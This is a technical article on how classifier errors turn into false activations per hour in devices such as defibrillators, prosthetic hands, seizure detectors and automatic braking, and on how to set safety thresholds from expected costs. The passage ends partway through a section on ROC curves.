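# False activations: how classifier errors cause harm when they trigger a device, and how safety targets are set

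## Error types and the number of false activations per hour

A false activation is an action that a device takes when none is needed. For example, a defibrillator might shock a heart that is beating normally, a car might brake on an empty road, or a powered hand might close while its wearer is reaching for something else. Such devices act on the output of a classifier, a program that sorts sensor readings into classes, here "condition present" and "condition absent". Every classifier makes mistakes, and when its output controls a motor or a high-voltage capacitor, a mistake can trigger a physical action. Engineers who set safety targets for these devices therefore need to know how many false activations to expect per hour of use. They cannot read this rate directly from the percentages in a classifier's test report.

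### From a sensor reading to an action

In a defibrillator, electrodes measure the voltage across the chest, and a classifier turns the last few seconds of signal into a score that rises with the evidence for a dangerous rhythm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the device acts. *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* (Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli) describes a classifier as a scoring function followed by a decision function that converts the score into a positive or negative label. When a device acts, it changes what its sensors measure next. A car that has begun to brake approaches the obstacle more slowly, and a prosthetic hand that has closed puts new loads on the muscles whose signals control it. The classifier then scores the new readings, and this loop often repeats many times a second.

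Each decision has one of four outcomes, and the table that counts them is the confusion matrix.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs "present" | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Classifier outputs "absent" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts. *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors* (Temko, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) defines them for programs that detect seizures in newborns' brain waves, but the definitions apply to any device. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is TP/(TP + FN), the share of real occasions that the classifier finds. Specificity is TN/(TN + FP), and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of positive outputs that were right. Recall and specificity each use only one column of the table,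 so they do not depend on how common the condition is. Precision uses both columns, so it changes as the condition becomes rarer or more common.

A false positive is a single wrong "present" output from the classifier. It may not trigger the device, because many devices have a persistence check, which requires the classifier to output "present" several times before the device acts. A false activation is one unneeded action by the device, however many false positives caused it. A missed detection is an occasion when the device should have acted but did not.

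### Which error does the damage

Which type of error does more harm depends on what the device does when it acts. A shock or a movement is dangerous in itself. A powered hand that closes at the wrong moment can trap a finger, while one that fails to close leaves a cup on the table. The hand's safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm when the right action is uncertain, is with the motor stopped, and a false activation takes it out of that state. An emergency stop on a factory robot instead brings the robot into its safe state, so a missed detection can injure somebody, while a false activation mostly results in lost production time.

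Some research on machine learning in safety systems treats activation as if it were always an emergency stop. Gharib and colleagues, whose running example is a detector of hacking attacks on a car's internal network, assume that only false negatives cause harm directly. They assume that false positives mostly reduce availability and usability, though they grant that these can lead to danger indirectly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) uses the same assumption in its classification measures, where missed detections lower safety and wrong activations lower availability. This is reasonable for a monitor that can only stop something, but not for a prosthesis, where false positives can cause harm directly.

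Other devices have no harmless error. If a defibrillator misses a lethal rhythm, the patient dies, and if it shocks a healthy rhythm, it causes pain and sometimes more serious harm. Emergency braking also belongs in this group when another car is following closely, although engineers tend to class it with the protective devices. Designers of such devices cannot reduce one error towards zero without regard to the other, so they need to compare the harm from both on a common scale.

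### Demands and hours

Hours of use provide that scale. Missed detections cannot outnumber the occasions on which a device should respond. Engineers call such an occasion a demand. The term comes from the automatic shutdown systems of process plants. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe demands as the events to which such a system must respond to bring the equipment it controls to a safe state. A white paper from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology describes a demand as a predefined state or event that requires a response.

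The demand rate, D, is the number of these occasions per hour. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies systems by demand rate. Low-demand systems face a demand less than once a year, high-demand systems face one more often, and in continuous mode the demand is always present. A seizure detector and a prosthetic hand will usually both be high-demand, but that class runs from two occasions a year to thousands an hour, and the difference matters a great deal for false activations.

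With recall r, a device misses (1 − r)D demands an hour. False activations have no such ceiling, because the classifier can err at every decision it makes while the condition is absent. Their number grows with the clock:

false positives per hour = decisions per second × 3,600 × false-positive rate

A classifier that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it produces 36 false positives an hour, or one every 100 seconds, even though its specificity of 99.9% would look excellent in a results table. Strictly, the hourly figure should be multiplied by the share of the hour in which the condition is absent, but for a rare condition that share is close to one.

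Suppose the device faces 10 real demands an hour and the classifier has a recall of 95%. The device then answers 9.5 demands and misses half a demand per hour. If every false positive triggers its own action, another 36 actions have no reason behind them, and precision is 9.5/(9.5 + 36), about 21%. Roughly four out of five actions are mistakes. In general, with F false activations per hour:

precision = rD / (rD + F)

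Lowering D causes the problem, as the following figures for a recall of 95% show. The right-hand column is for a classifier with a false-positive rate a hundred times lower, or one error in 100,000 decisions.

| Real demands | Precision at 36 false activations an hour | Precision at 0.36 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 21% | 96% |
| 1 an hour | 2.6% | 73% |
| 1 a day | 0.11% | 9.9% |
| 1 a year | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

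The classifier is the same in every row. The differences between rows illustrate what statisticians call the base-rate effect, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) expresses per decision rather than per hour. If prevalence p is the share of cases in which the condition is present, precision equals p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate). With recall and the false-positive rate fixed, precision approaches zero as p does. The hourly form suits devices better because one demand usually spans many decisions, but the device responds to it only once.

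A device with low precision can still be good. An emergency stop that trips falsely twice for every real emergency has a precision of one third, but if emergencies come once in ten years, it trips falsely only about twice a decade, which is excellent. The precision a device needs depends on how much harm each false activation does, so it has to be decided when safety targets are set.

A high demand rate can make a detector look more reliable. In *Associative cued asynchronous BCI induces cortical plasticity in stroke patients* (Niazi, Navid and colleagues, 2022), nine stroke patients tried to lift the foot of their weakened leg while a detector read their brain waves. When it registered an attempt, it triggered an electrical pulse to a nerve in the leg. Running continuously, it caught 82.7% of the attempts and produced 0.99 false detections a minute, or 59 an hour. Because the patients made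 about 62 attempts in 9.4 minutes, or nearly 400 an hour, roughly 85% of the pulses followed a real attempt. If the same detector controlled a device that its user wanted ten times an hour, the formula predicts that only 12% of activations would be intended.

Niazi and colleagues also tested a version in which the detector worked only while a screen was cueing the patient to move. False detections fell to 0.52 a minute because the detector made fewer decisions while the patient was idle, and recall did not change significantly. This method requires the need for the device to be predictable, which it is not for a prosthesis or a crash-avoidance system.

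### A brain-computer interface from 2007

A brain-computer interface lets a person control a device through brain signals alone. Most early designs were synchronous, meaning they took commands only in periods set by the system. A self-paced interface runs all the time and should produce no output when its user is not trying to control anything, which is most of the time.

*Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* (Bashashati, Ward and Birch, 2007) describes an interface that can output right hand, left hand or nothing. One detector checked sixteen times a second for movement of either hand. When it found a movement, a second detector classified it as right or left. Four able-bodied volunteers wore electrodes on the scalp and extended one hand or the other whenever a moving box on a screen reached its target, about 150 times per hand. The researchers analysed the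 recordings afterwards.

With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the system found and correctly labelled 40.1% of the movements on average, using the better of two designs for each person. Individual results ranged from 31.6% to 54%. When the system only had to detect that a hand had moved, the average was 58.1%. This was progress in engineering terms, because an earlier switch that recognised a single finger movement had reached 41% at the same false-positive rate but offered only one command.

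Bashashati and colleagues nevertheless judged a false-positive rate of 1% unsuitable for real-world use, since it corresponds to "one false activation every six seconds". At sixteen decisions a second, a 1% rate produces 0.16 false activations a second, or 576 an hour. For a user who gives ten commands an hour, precision would be about 0.7%. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The movement detector's recall approached 100% once the false-positive rate went above 3%, but that rate produces more than 1,700 false activations an hour.

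Recall here is measured per movement, but the false-positive rate is measured per decision. The researchers credited the system with a movement if it activated at least once between a quarter of a second before the movement and half a second after it, a window that holds twelve decisions. They counted false positives only outside those windows. A detector that fired at random on 1% of its decisions would therefore get credit for about 11% of the movements. Movements came every 6.7 seconds on average, and the idle data consisted of the short gaps between them. The researchers supposed that such gaps were the hardest kind of idle data, which may be right, but they also asked for tests in which people do other mental tasks. This experiment doesn't show how the system would behave during a conversation or a meal.

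Errors are hard to count in self-paced use because no instrument records what the user intended. *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments* describes two ways around this. Either the system tells the user when to switch, or the user reports immediately whether a switch was correct, as Niazi's patients did by extending a finger. Researchers are still working on the idle problem itself. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), for example, describes a design with a dedicated gate that first separates rest from task.

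### Why errors come in runs

In practice, false positives cluster, whereas the six-second figure is based on each one being a separate, evenly spaced activation. They cluster partly because successive decisions share data. The newborn seizure detector of Temko and colleagues, for example, classifies eight-second stretches of signal that overlap by half and then averages the result over as many as 15 of them, so neighbouring outputs are based largely on the same readings. Errors also cluster because their causes outside the classifier, such as a loose electrode, a chewing jaw or a low sun in the camera, last far longer than a tenth of a second and are still present at the next decision.

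If the 36 false positives an hour from the earlier example came in runs of twelve, and each run caused one action, the device would act falsely three times an hour instead of 36, with no change to the classifier. But runs also make a persistence check less effective than it would be against independent errors, because the check stops short runs and lets long ones through.

Errors also cluster by person. *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* reports an algorithm that averaged 0.087 false positives an hour, about two a day. One participant had 99 in 93 hours, six times the rate of the next worst, and seven had none. The average doesn't describe what any of these eight people experienced.

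Seizure detectors tend to miss seizures in the same patients, but their false positives overlap much less. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia et al., 2025) compared 28 detectors on the same recordings from 65 patients. In 15 of those patients, none of the five top-ranked detectors found a single seizure. For 91% of the false positives, however, fewer than a quarter of the detectors made the same mistake, which suggests that false positives come more from the peculiarities of each algorithm than from a few signals that mislead every detector.

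### Counting windows and counting events

Because errors come in runs, the same recording gets different scores under window counting and event counting. Window counting, also known as sample-based or epoch-based scoring, treats every decision as a separate test. Event counting joins consecutive positive decisions into one detected event and checks whether it overlaps a real one.

The longer the gap across which a joining rule merges detections, the fewer false alarms are reported. Some of the newborn studies that Temko and colleagues draw on merge false detections less than 30 seconds apart. *Automated Epileptic Seizure Detection Based on Wearable ECG and PPG* merges those within a minute of each other, and SzCORE, a scoring standard for seizure detectors, merges events less than 90 seconds apart.

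Temko and colleagues show that false detections can become much longer while their hourly number stays the same. They widened every detection by a margin on either side, which they call a collar, and for each width chose the threshold that gave exactly one false detection an hour. Without a collar, the system found about 83% of the seizures, and an average false detection lasted 0.7 minutes. With a collar of roughly three minutes, it found about 98%, but an average false detection lasted around 12 minutes. Its specificity by windows had also fallen to 0.53, meaning that it flagged almost half of all seizure-free time. Much of that time came immediately before or after correctly detected seizures, so it did not add to the count of false detections. They propose reporting the mean duration of a false detection alongside the hourly count. Duration matters for a stimulator or a brake because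 12 minutes of unneeded action is a different hazard from 40 seconds of it.

The two counts can also disagree in the opposite direction. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) scored several detectors both ways in *SzCORE*. One found 37% of the seizures in a dataset but only 10.8% of the seizure seconds. Another, tested on different recordings, was correct for 70% of the seconds it flagged but only 19% of the events. This would be expected from a detector that makes a few long correct detections and many brief false ones, and this one produced 34 false events a day. The standard calls for both sets of scores. It deliberately omits specificity and accuracy because seizure-free seconds are so numerous that both measures would be extremely high for any detector, and because "non-events" can't be defined or counted.

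For a device that acts physically, each action should count as an event, and the rule for merging detections into one event should match how the hardware behaves. If a powered hand closes, opens and closes again within 90 seconds, its wearer has experienced two closures. Timing needs a separate record because, in event counting, any overlap between a detection and a real event is a success. *RobustSeiz* (2026) reports the delay of each detection as well as the usual scores, because a late alarm uses up time for treatment even when the seizure counts as detected.

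### Test sets without idle time

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and it is nearly useless for rare conditions. If a condition is present in 1% of cases, a classifier that never detects anything is 99% accurate. Researchers often respond by using a test set with about as many positive examples as negative ones. This exposes a classifier that never detects anything, but it also leaves out the idle time that makes up most of a device's operation. The review *EEG datasets for seizure detection and prediction* notes that two datasets with balanced classes consist of non-continuous segments taken from longer recordings and do not represent how seizures really unfold.

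*A High Accuracy Electrographic Seizure Classifier Trained Using Semi-Supervised Labeling* describes a classifier that sorts recordings from an implanted brain stimulator, most of them 90 seconds long. Its best version correctly labelled 94.3% of the recordings with seizures and 97.2% of those without. The test data had about one recording with a seizure for every two without, and at that ratio precision is about 95%. If the same classifier ran continuously, it would label 40 stretches of 90 seconds an hour on each channel. At an error rate of 2.8%, that would produce 1.1 false positives an hour per channel, or 27 a day. For a patient with one seizure a day, precision would drop to about 3%.

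This conversion is rough. The implant had stored the test recordings because something in the signal triggered its detector, so ordinary quiet stretches may well be easier to classify, and the paper warns that continuous use might require changes to the model. But the classifier did much worse on scalp recordings from another source, labelling only 72% of the seizure-free samples correctly. The same conversion would give 11 false positives an hour.

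The competition of Dan and colleagues removes the need for such guesses, because it tested 28 detectors on continuous recordings. These covered 4,360 hours and contained 398 seizures, about one every 11 hours. The winner found 37% of the seizures with 1.34 false positives a day and a precision of 29%. Another entry found 99% but produced 290 false positives a day, one every five minutes, with a precision of 1%. The formula predicts 0.7% for that entry, close to the reported figure. It predicts 38% for the winner, more than the reported 29%, because the organisers averaged precision over patients and entered a zero for anyone in whom a detector found nothing. Nearly all the developers had reported far better scores on data they chose themselves. Even the competition recordings favour the detectors, since the hospital included only patients who had at least one seizure during a recording that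 lasted at most about four days. Someone who wears such a detector at home and has one seizure a month would see a precision of about 1% from the winner and well below 1% from the entry that found 99% of seizures.

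## How a false activation becomes harm

Most false activations hurt nobody. A powered hand that closes on empty air is a nuisance to its wearer, but the same movement a minute later, with a child's fingers in the way, causes an injury. To get from false activations per hour to injuries per hour, engineers multiply by the chance of everything else that has to go wrong:

harmful events per hour = F × P(hazard) × P(no recovery)

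F is again the number of false activations per hour. P(hazard) is the chance that the situation is hazardous when the device acts, and P(no recovery) is the chance that nobody stops or reverses the action in time. Engineers weight each harmful event by its severity, or keep a separate count for each grade of injury. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls P(hazard) "exposure" and P(no recovery) "controllability", and it also uses the term "severity".

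Suppose a prosthetic hand closes falsely three times an hour. If 2% of those closures catch something that the hand could hurt or spill, and the wearer reacts too late in 10% of those cases, the hand causes harm 3 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.006 times an hour. For someone who wears the hand ten hours a day, that is once every 17 days. If 1% of these events need medical treatment, the wearer will need treatment about once every four and a half years. Halving any factor halves the harm, so softer fingertips or a quicker release can reduce harm as much as a better classifier.

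A diary of the wearer's day isn't enough to estimate P(hazard), the probability that a false activation happens in a hazardous situation, because false activations aren't spread evenly over the day. A hand may misfire mostly when the arm is straining, which may be mostly when it is holding something heavy or hot. If the wearer spends 2% of the day in hazardous situations but false activations are five times as frequent then as at other times, P(hazard) is about 9%.

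### What sets each factor

Severity depends first on the force of the action and how long it lasts. If a motorized hand takes a second to close and the motor stops after a tenth of a second, the fingers have moved a tenth of the distance and may not have touched anything. Some actions are harmless however long they last. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) describes cameras that control a building's ventilation by detecting people. In that system, a false positive mainly wastes energy, while a missed person gets too little fresh air.

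Recovery depends on whether anyone can reverse the action, and how quickly. A hand can open again and a slowed car can speed up, but nobody can undo an electric shock. Even when the action is reversible, a person has to notice it, recognise it as a mistake and cancel it before the harm occurs. These steps usually take a second or more, so P(no recovery) is one for a shock that is over in milliseconds.

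Both probabilities are different for bystanders. The wearer of a powered hand knows that it sometimes misfires and can learn to stop it. Someone shaking that hand has neither the knowledge nor the chance to learn, and the same is true of a driver behind a car that brakes for no reason.

### What the loop adds

In a control loop, the device's action changes the next sensor reading, so the error may correct itself, persist or grow. The formula so far leaves this out because it assumes that a false activation lasts a fixed time.

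An error corrects itself when the action removes its cause. When a car brakes for a misread reflection, its angle to the reflection soon changes, and the classifier may then stop misreading it. An error persists when the action doesn't affect its cause, such as a loose electrode. An error grows when the action produces more of the signal that triggered it. If a prosthetic hand closes unexpectedly, the wearer may tense their arm, and a classifier that reads muscle activity may classify that tension as a command to grip harder.

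The direction of an error can matter more than its size. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, use the example of a motor that must keep a pendulum upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians and the vision system estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the right way. An estimate of zero is off by the same amount, but the motor then does nothing and the pendulum falls further.

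### Isolated errors and long runs

For many devices, a single false positive is too short to do damage, but a long enough run of consecutive false positives can. Safety engineers sometimes call such a run a hazardous error sequence. Its frequency depends on the false-positive rate and on the chance that one false positive is immediately followed by another.

The table uses the earlier example of ten decisions a second and 36 false positives an hour, with the assumption that a run becomes hazardous after two seconds, or 20 decisions.

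| Chance that another false positive follows | Average run | Runs an hour | Runs of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 decisions | 18 | one in 29,000 hours |
| 90% | 10 decisions | 3.6 | one in 2 hours |
| 99% | 100 decisions | 0.36 | one in 3.4 hours |

All three classifiers have the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a reader could not distinguish them from a test report that gave only that rate. Hazardous runs are about 14,000 times as frequent in the second row as in the first. They are slightly less frequent in the last row than in the second, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, but each run lasts far longer.

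Missed detections behave similarly. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead, the car can miss it for 3.75 seconds and still stop, ignoring reaction time. At ten decisions a second, the car can still avoid a collision by braking hard after 37 consecutive misses, but not after 38. The classifier therefore has to detect the obstacle reliably before the car is within stopping distance of it. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes measuring the greatest distance within which a system detects objects consistently, because the usual scores are calculated one frame at a time.

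### Computing whether a car stops

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) show how to trace a classifier's errors through a car's controller to their effect on the road. They model the road as a row of 65 cells with a sidewalk beside cell 57. The sidewalk holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this doesn't change as the car approaches. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. In either case, it must never stop before cell 56. The researchers write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen.

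The calculation starts by converting each column of the confusion matrix into probabilities. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "other object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. The controller acts on whichever label it receives. It speeds up towards the maximum for "empty", slows to speed 1 and keeps going for "other object", and follows a plan to stop at cell 56 for "pedestrian". The car can change its speed by only one unit per step.

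Next, for every combination of position and speed, the researchers work out where the car would go under each label and add that label's probability to the probability of the move. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called Storm then computes the probability that the car meets its requirements from a given starting speed. It does this separately for each possibility of what is actually on the sidewalk, because the controller's response to each label is fixed and only the labels are random.

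A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 has 55 cells to cover before its stopping point. Since 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, it must slow down at each of ten steps. At the first nine, either "pedestrian" or "other object" makes it slow down, with a combined probability of 12/15. At the last step, only "pedestrian" stops the car. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. Badithela and colleagues print 0.895 for this case, which can't be right because the last step alone limits the probability to 0.67. The error seems to be a misplaced decimal point.

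A car with a maximum speed of 1 needs only that last label, so it stops for the pedestrian 67% of the time. In general, the probability of stopping falls as speed rises, because a fast car passes through more cells per step and has fewer chances to make up for an error. In this example, confusing a pedestrian with another object is harmless until the last step, because the car slows down either way.

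False stops also become rarer as speed rises. When the sidewalk is empty, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 3/15, so a car limited to speed 1 stops unnecessarily 20% of the time. A car traveling at speed 5, 15 cells short of the stopping point, would need five wrong labels in a row to make a false stop, which has a probability of (5/15)⁴ × 3/15, or 0.25%.

The controller's response to a correct label can also make a false stop more likely. In one set of runs, Badithela and colleagues made the classifier equally likely to mislabel an object or an empty sidewalk as a pedestrian. The car still made more false stops when an object was present, because it had already slowed down for the object.

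### Independent errors and the meaning of precision

These calculations draw a new label independently at every step. Real errors occur in runs, so we can also try the opposite extreme, in which the classifier keeps one label for the whole approach.

| Probability that the car stops | New label at every step | One label throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present, start in cell 1 at speed 10 | 9% | 67% |
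| Sidewalk empty, 15 cells short at speed 5 | 0.25% | 20% |

Real classifiers probably fall between the two columns. The columns differ 80-fold for false stops, so a confusion matrix without information about runs gives only a rough idea of how often the car brakes when nobody is there. Assuming independence could make false stops look much rarer than they are, so it is not a cautious assumption here.

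Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall for a car with a maximum speed of 5. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped for more pedestrians but also stopped more often when there were none. When either measure alone was maximised, the car failed one of the requirements, which is a reasonable argument against always favouring recall in safety-critical systems.

The precision values in this experiment depend on how common pedestrians are assumed to be. The paper's formula divides the true-positive rate by the sum of the true-positive and false-positive rates, which equals precision only if positives and negatives are equally common. The plotted results instead assume that pedestrians, objects and empty sidewalks each make up a third of cases. With that mix, a precision and recall of 90% imply a false-positive rate of 5%. If only one sidewalk in a hundred has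 a pedestrian, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of about 15%. The stopping probabilities don't change, because each one applies to a known situation. The researchers note that anyone who knows how often each situation occurs can combine these probabilities into an overall figure. The demand rate is needed for that calculation.

### Later versions of the method

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Pasareanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the approach to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They estimated the error probabilities, with confidence intervals, from 11,108 test samples. Their confusion matrices cover the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A misreading of either moves the aircraft, which changes the next camera image.

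In the 2021 model, the classifier is as accurate from 50 cells away as from one. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, make a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance. They also score whether the detector found any pedestrians in a group, because a car stops for a group of five whether the detector finds one of them or all five. Within ten metres, a detector using a single camera found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%). Counted by frame, it detected pedestrians in 22 of the 81 frames that contained them and no other obstacles (27%).

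The detector did badly partly because its developers had trained it on a different set of images. Even at a maximum speed of 1, the car met its requirements only about 20% of the time. Using separate matrices for each distance roughly doubled the computed probability of meeting them at low speeds. In tests with artificial matrices, that probability approached 100% when the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians. The model still leaves out moving objects and tracking between frames.

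It also leaves out most of the false-activation problem. The researchers ignored detections that matched no labelled object, reasoning that a well-labelled dataset should contain few of them. All 2,722 empty frames in the nearest band therefore count as correct, and a car in this model can never stop on an empty road for an object that isn't there.

### Measuring the effect of each error

Other researchers keep the ordinary test recordings but weight each error by its likely consequences. *EPSM* (2025) argues that systems with high precision and recall can still make the errors that lead to severe accidents, and proposes a combined safety score for object and lane detection. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a metric that checks whether a missed object will come closer to the car than is safe, estimates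 the impact speed and multiplies the score by a factor for the expected injury. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.5 for a serious injury and zero for a probable death. Phantom objects also lower the score, but the metric doesn't weight them by severity.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do give phantoms a cost of their own. For every frame in which a phantom persists, they calculate the braking it would demand:

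a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

Here Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on the phantom, R is the distance to it and t is the system's reaction time, 0.3 seconds. The loss of speed is the required braking a, averaged over the frames that demand braking, multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. In one recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², which is gentle, but the calculated loss of speed was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

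How long phantom cars last affects which system looks better. On one dataset, the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than the detector CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer or required more braking, and they caused about 50% more speed loss in total. On a second dataset, the order was reversed.

The measure is for ranking phantoms, and its values are not real losses of speed. In this open-loop calculation, the recorded cars never reacted to the phantoms, so the score keeps accumulating. The worst single phantom scored 200 metres a second, more than 700 km/h, because the calculation applied maximum braking for 20 seconds, long after a real car would have stopped. The measure also ranks 12 seconds of light braking at 1.5 m/s² above 1.5 seconds at 6.4 m/s², although the harder braking would probably put a driver close behind in more danger.

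Between 65% and 93% of errors in the study fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds for a critical error. These figures are a rough guide to how small P(hazard) can be, but they depend heavily on the test for whether a collision is possible. The main test considers every movement the car and the object could make within set acceleration limits, without a map of lanes. Under this test, 12,562 phantoms in the first dataset were critical, compared with 99 under a stricter test that followed only one predicted path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify a vehicle as safe.

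Researchers can check such scores in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car reacts to its own errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a score based on whether the predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car, and compares it with the collision rate in simulation. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation between two open-loop scores, but its value depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

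### Training a detector on the errors that matter

If errors differ so much in their consequences, a developer can reduce harm without reducing the number of errors. Corso and colleagues tried this in 2022 on a camera system that detects other aircraft and issues commands to climb or descend. They first computed how risky it would be to fail to detect another aircraft in each situation, working backwards from how close the two aircraft would end up. The risk was greatest when there was just enough time left to avoid a collision, and low when the other aircraft was so close that detecting it would no longer help.

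They used these risks to change the training in two ways. They added a term to the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimise, to penalise low confidence in situations where a detection mattered, and they generated more training images of those situations while keeping the total at 10,000. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without any action. They defined a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally.

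The new images alone reduced near collisions by 33%, the new loss term alone helped only slightly, and the two together reduced near collisions by 37%. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.79 and recall from 0.38 to 0.39, both within the variation between training runs, so a buyer comparing the two detectors on precision and recall would have seen no reason to prefer the safer one. The low recall is less of a concern because it applies to single images, and the camera takes many images during an encounter.

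The experiment covers only missed detections, however. Corso and colleagues assume that false positives reduce efficiency but don't affect collision risk. That is reasonable with two aircraft in the sky, but in busier airspace an unneeded climb could put an aircraft in the path of a third. The precision figures also don't show how often the detector would report an aircraft in empty sky, because every test image had another aircraft in view.

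### Loss of trust

A false activation that injures nobody directly still affects the person who experiences it. Users who stop trusting a device may switch it off, as some drivers do with automatic braking and some factory workers do with machine guards, or leave it on but override it by habit. A user's immediate reaction can also cause harm, for example if they jerk an arm away and hit something.

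All of this costs real detections, which a laboratory measurement of recall leaves out:

effective recall = recall × share of demands with the device on × share of correct activations that the user allows

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95%, and its user has it switched on for 60% of demands and cancels a fifth of its correct activations. Effective recall is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 46%. A habit of overriding the device lowers P(no recovery) for false activations, but it also leads users to cancel correct ones. Users can avoid this only if they can quickly tell the two apart, and a user who could always do that would have little need for the device.

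Through this mechanism, even errors that pose no direct hazard can cause harm. When the hand closes on empty air, P(hazard) is zero, so the error adds nothing to the harm formula, but a wearer who sees this happen 30 times a day may stop wearing the hand. None of the metrics above includes this effect. Its size depends on the users and on how annoying each false activation is, so developers have to measure it in people who use the device in daily life.

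The formula gives a break-even point even without exact figures. Suppose one version of a device has a recall of 95% and frequent false activations, and another has a recall of 80% and hardly any. If users always leave the second version on and never override either one, the first is better only if it is on for at least 84% of demands.

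## Choosing the threshold at which the device acts

The two versions in that comparison could be one classifier with two different thresholds. Lowering the threshold raises recall but adds false activations. To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how bad a missed detection is relative to a false activation.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose the classifier's score is the probability p that the condition is present. Let C_FP be the harm of acting when the condition is absent, and C_FN the harm of not acting when it is present. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting does less harm on average when

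p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times worse than a false activation, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At that probability, the device acts wrongly 50 times for each time it acts correctly, and the 50 false activations together do as much harm as the one miss that acting prevents. If a false activation is 50 times worse, as it might be for a powered hand strong enough to crush a finger, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. A classifier that picks the more likely of two classes has a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

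Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply the rule to a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between extensive and conservative surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unneeded extensive operations for each needed one. In a test on 894 women, the model flagged 578, of whom 414 had cancer, and it missed 20 cancers. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds, from 5% to 40%. Choosing 5% means treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unneeded operation, while choosing 40% means treating it as 1.5 times as bad.

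### Which costs to count

A needed shock hurts too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version of the rule with a cost for each of the four outcomes. If doing nothing when nothing is wrong is free, and a correct activation costs C_TP, the threshold becomes

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP)

Suppose a shock does 5 units of harm whether or not the patient needs it. If an untreated rhythm does 100 units of harm, counting the harm from needed shocks raises the threshold only from 4.8% to 5%. A milder rhythm that usually stops by itself might do only 10 units of harm on average if untreated, and the threshold then rises from 33% to 50%. If the shock does as much harm as the rhythm it treats, the threshold reaches 100% and the device should never act.

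All four costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the cost table in a public dataset of loan applicants because it charges the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. This error distorts the bank's total but not its threshold, which is one in six with or without the correction. An engineer who counts the pain of unneeded shocks but not of needed ones makes a similar error that does change the threshold.

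For a device that decides many times a second, C_FN depends on when the error happens. Missing a distant obstacle once does almost no harm, but the same error at the edge of a car's stopping distance can cause a collision. C_FN is therefore the cost of waiting for one more decision, and the best threshold falls as time runs out. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that costs that differ from case to case call for a different threshold in each, so the rule can handle this change.

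### The base rate and the ROC curve

As the threshold falls, recall and the false-positive rate rise together. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. If b is the base rate, the share of decisions for which the condition is present, the expected cost per decision is

b × (1 − recall) × C_FN + (1 − b) × false-positive rate × C_FP

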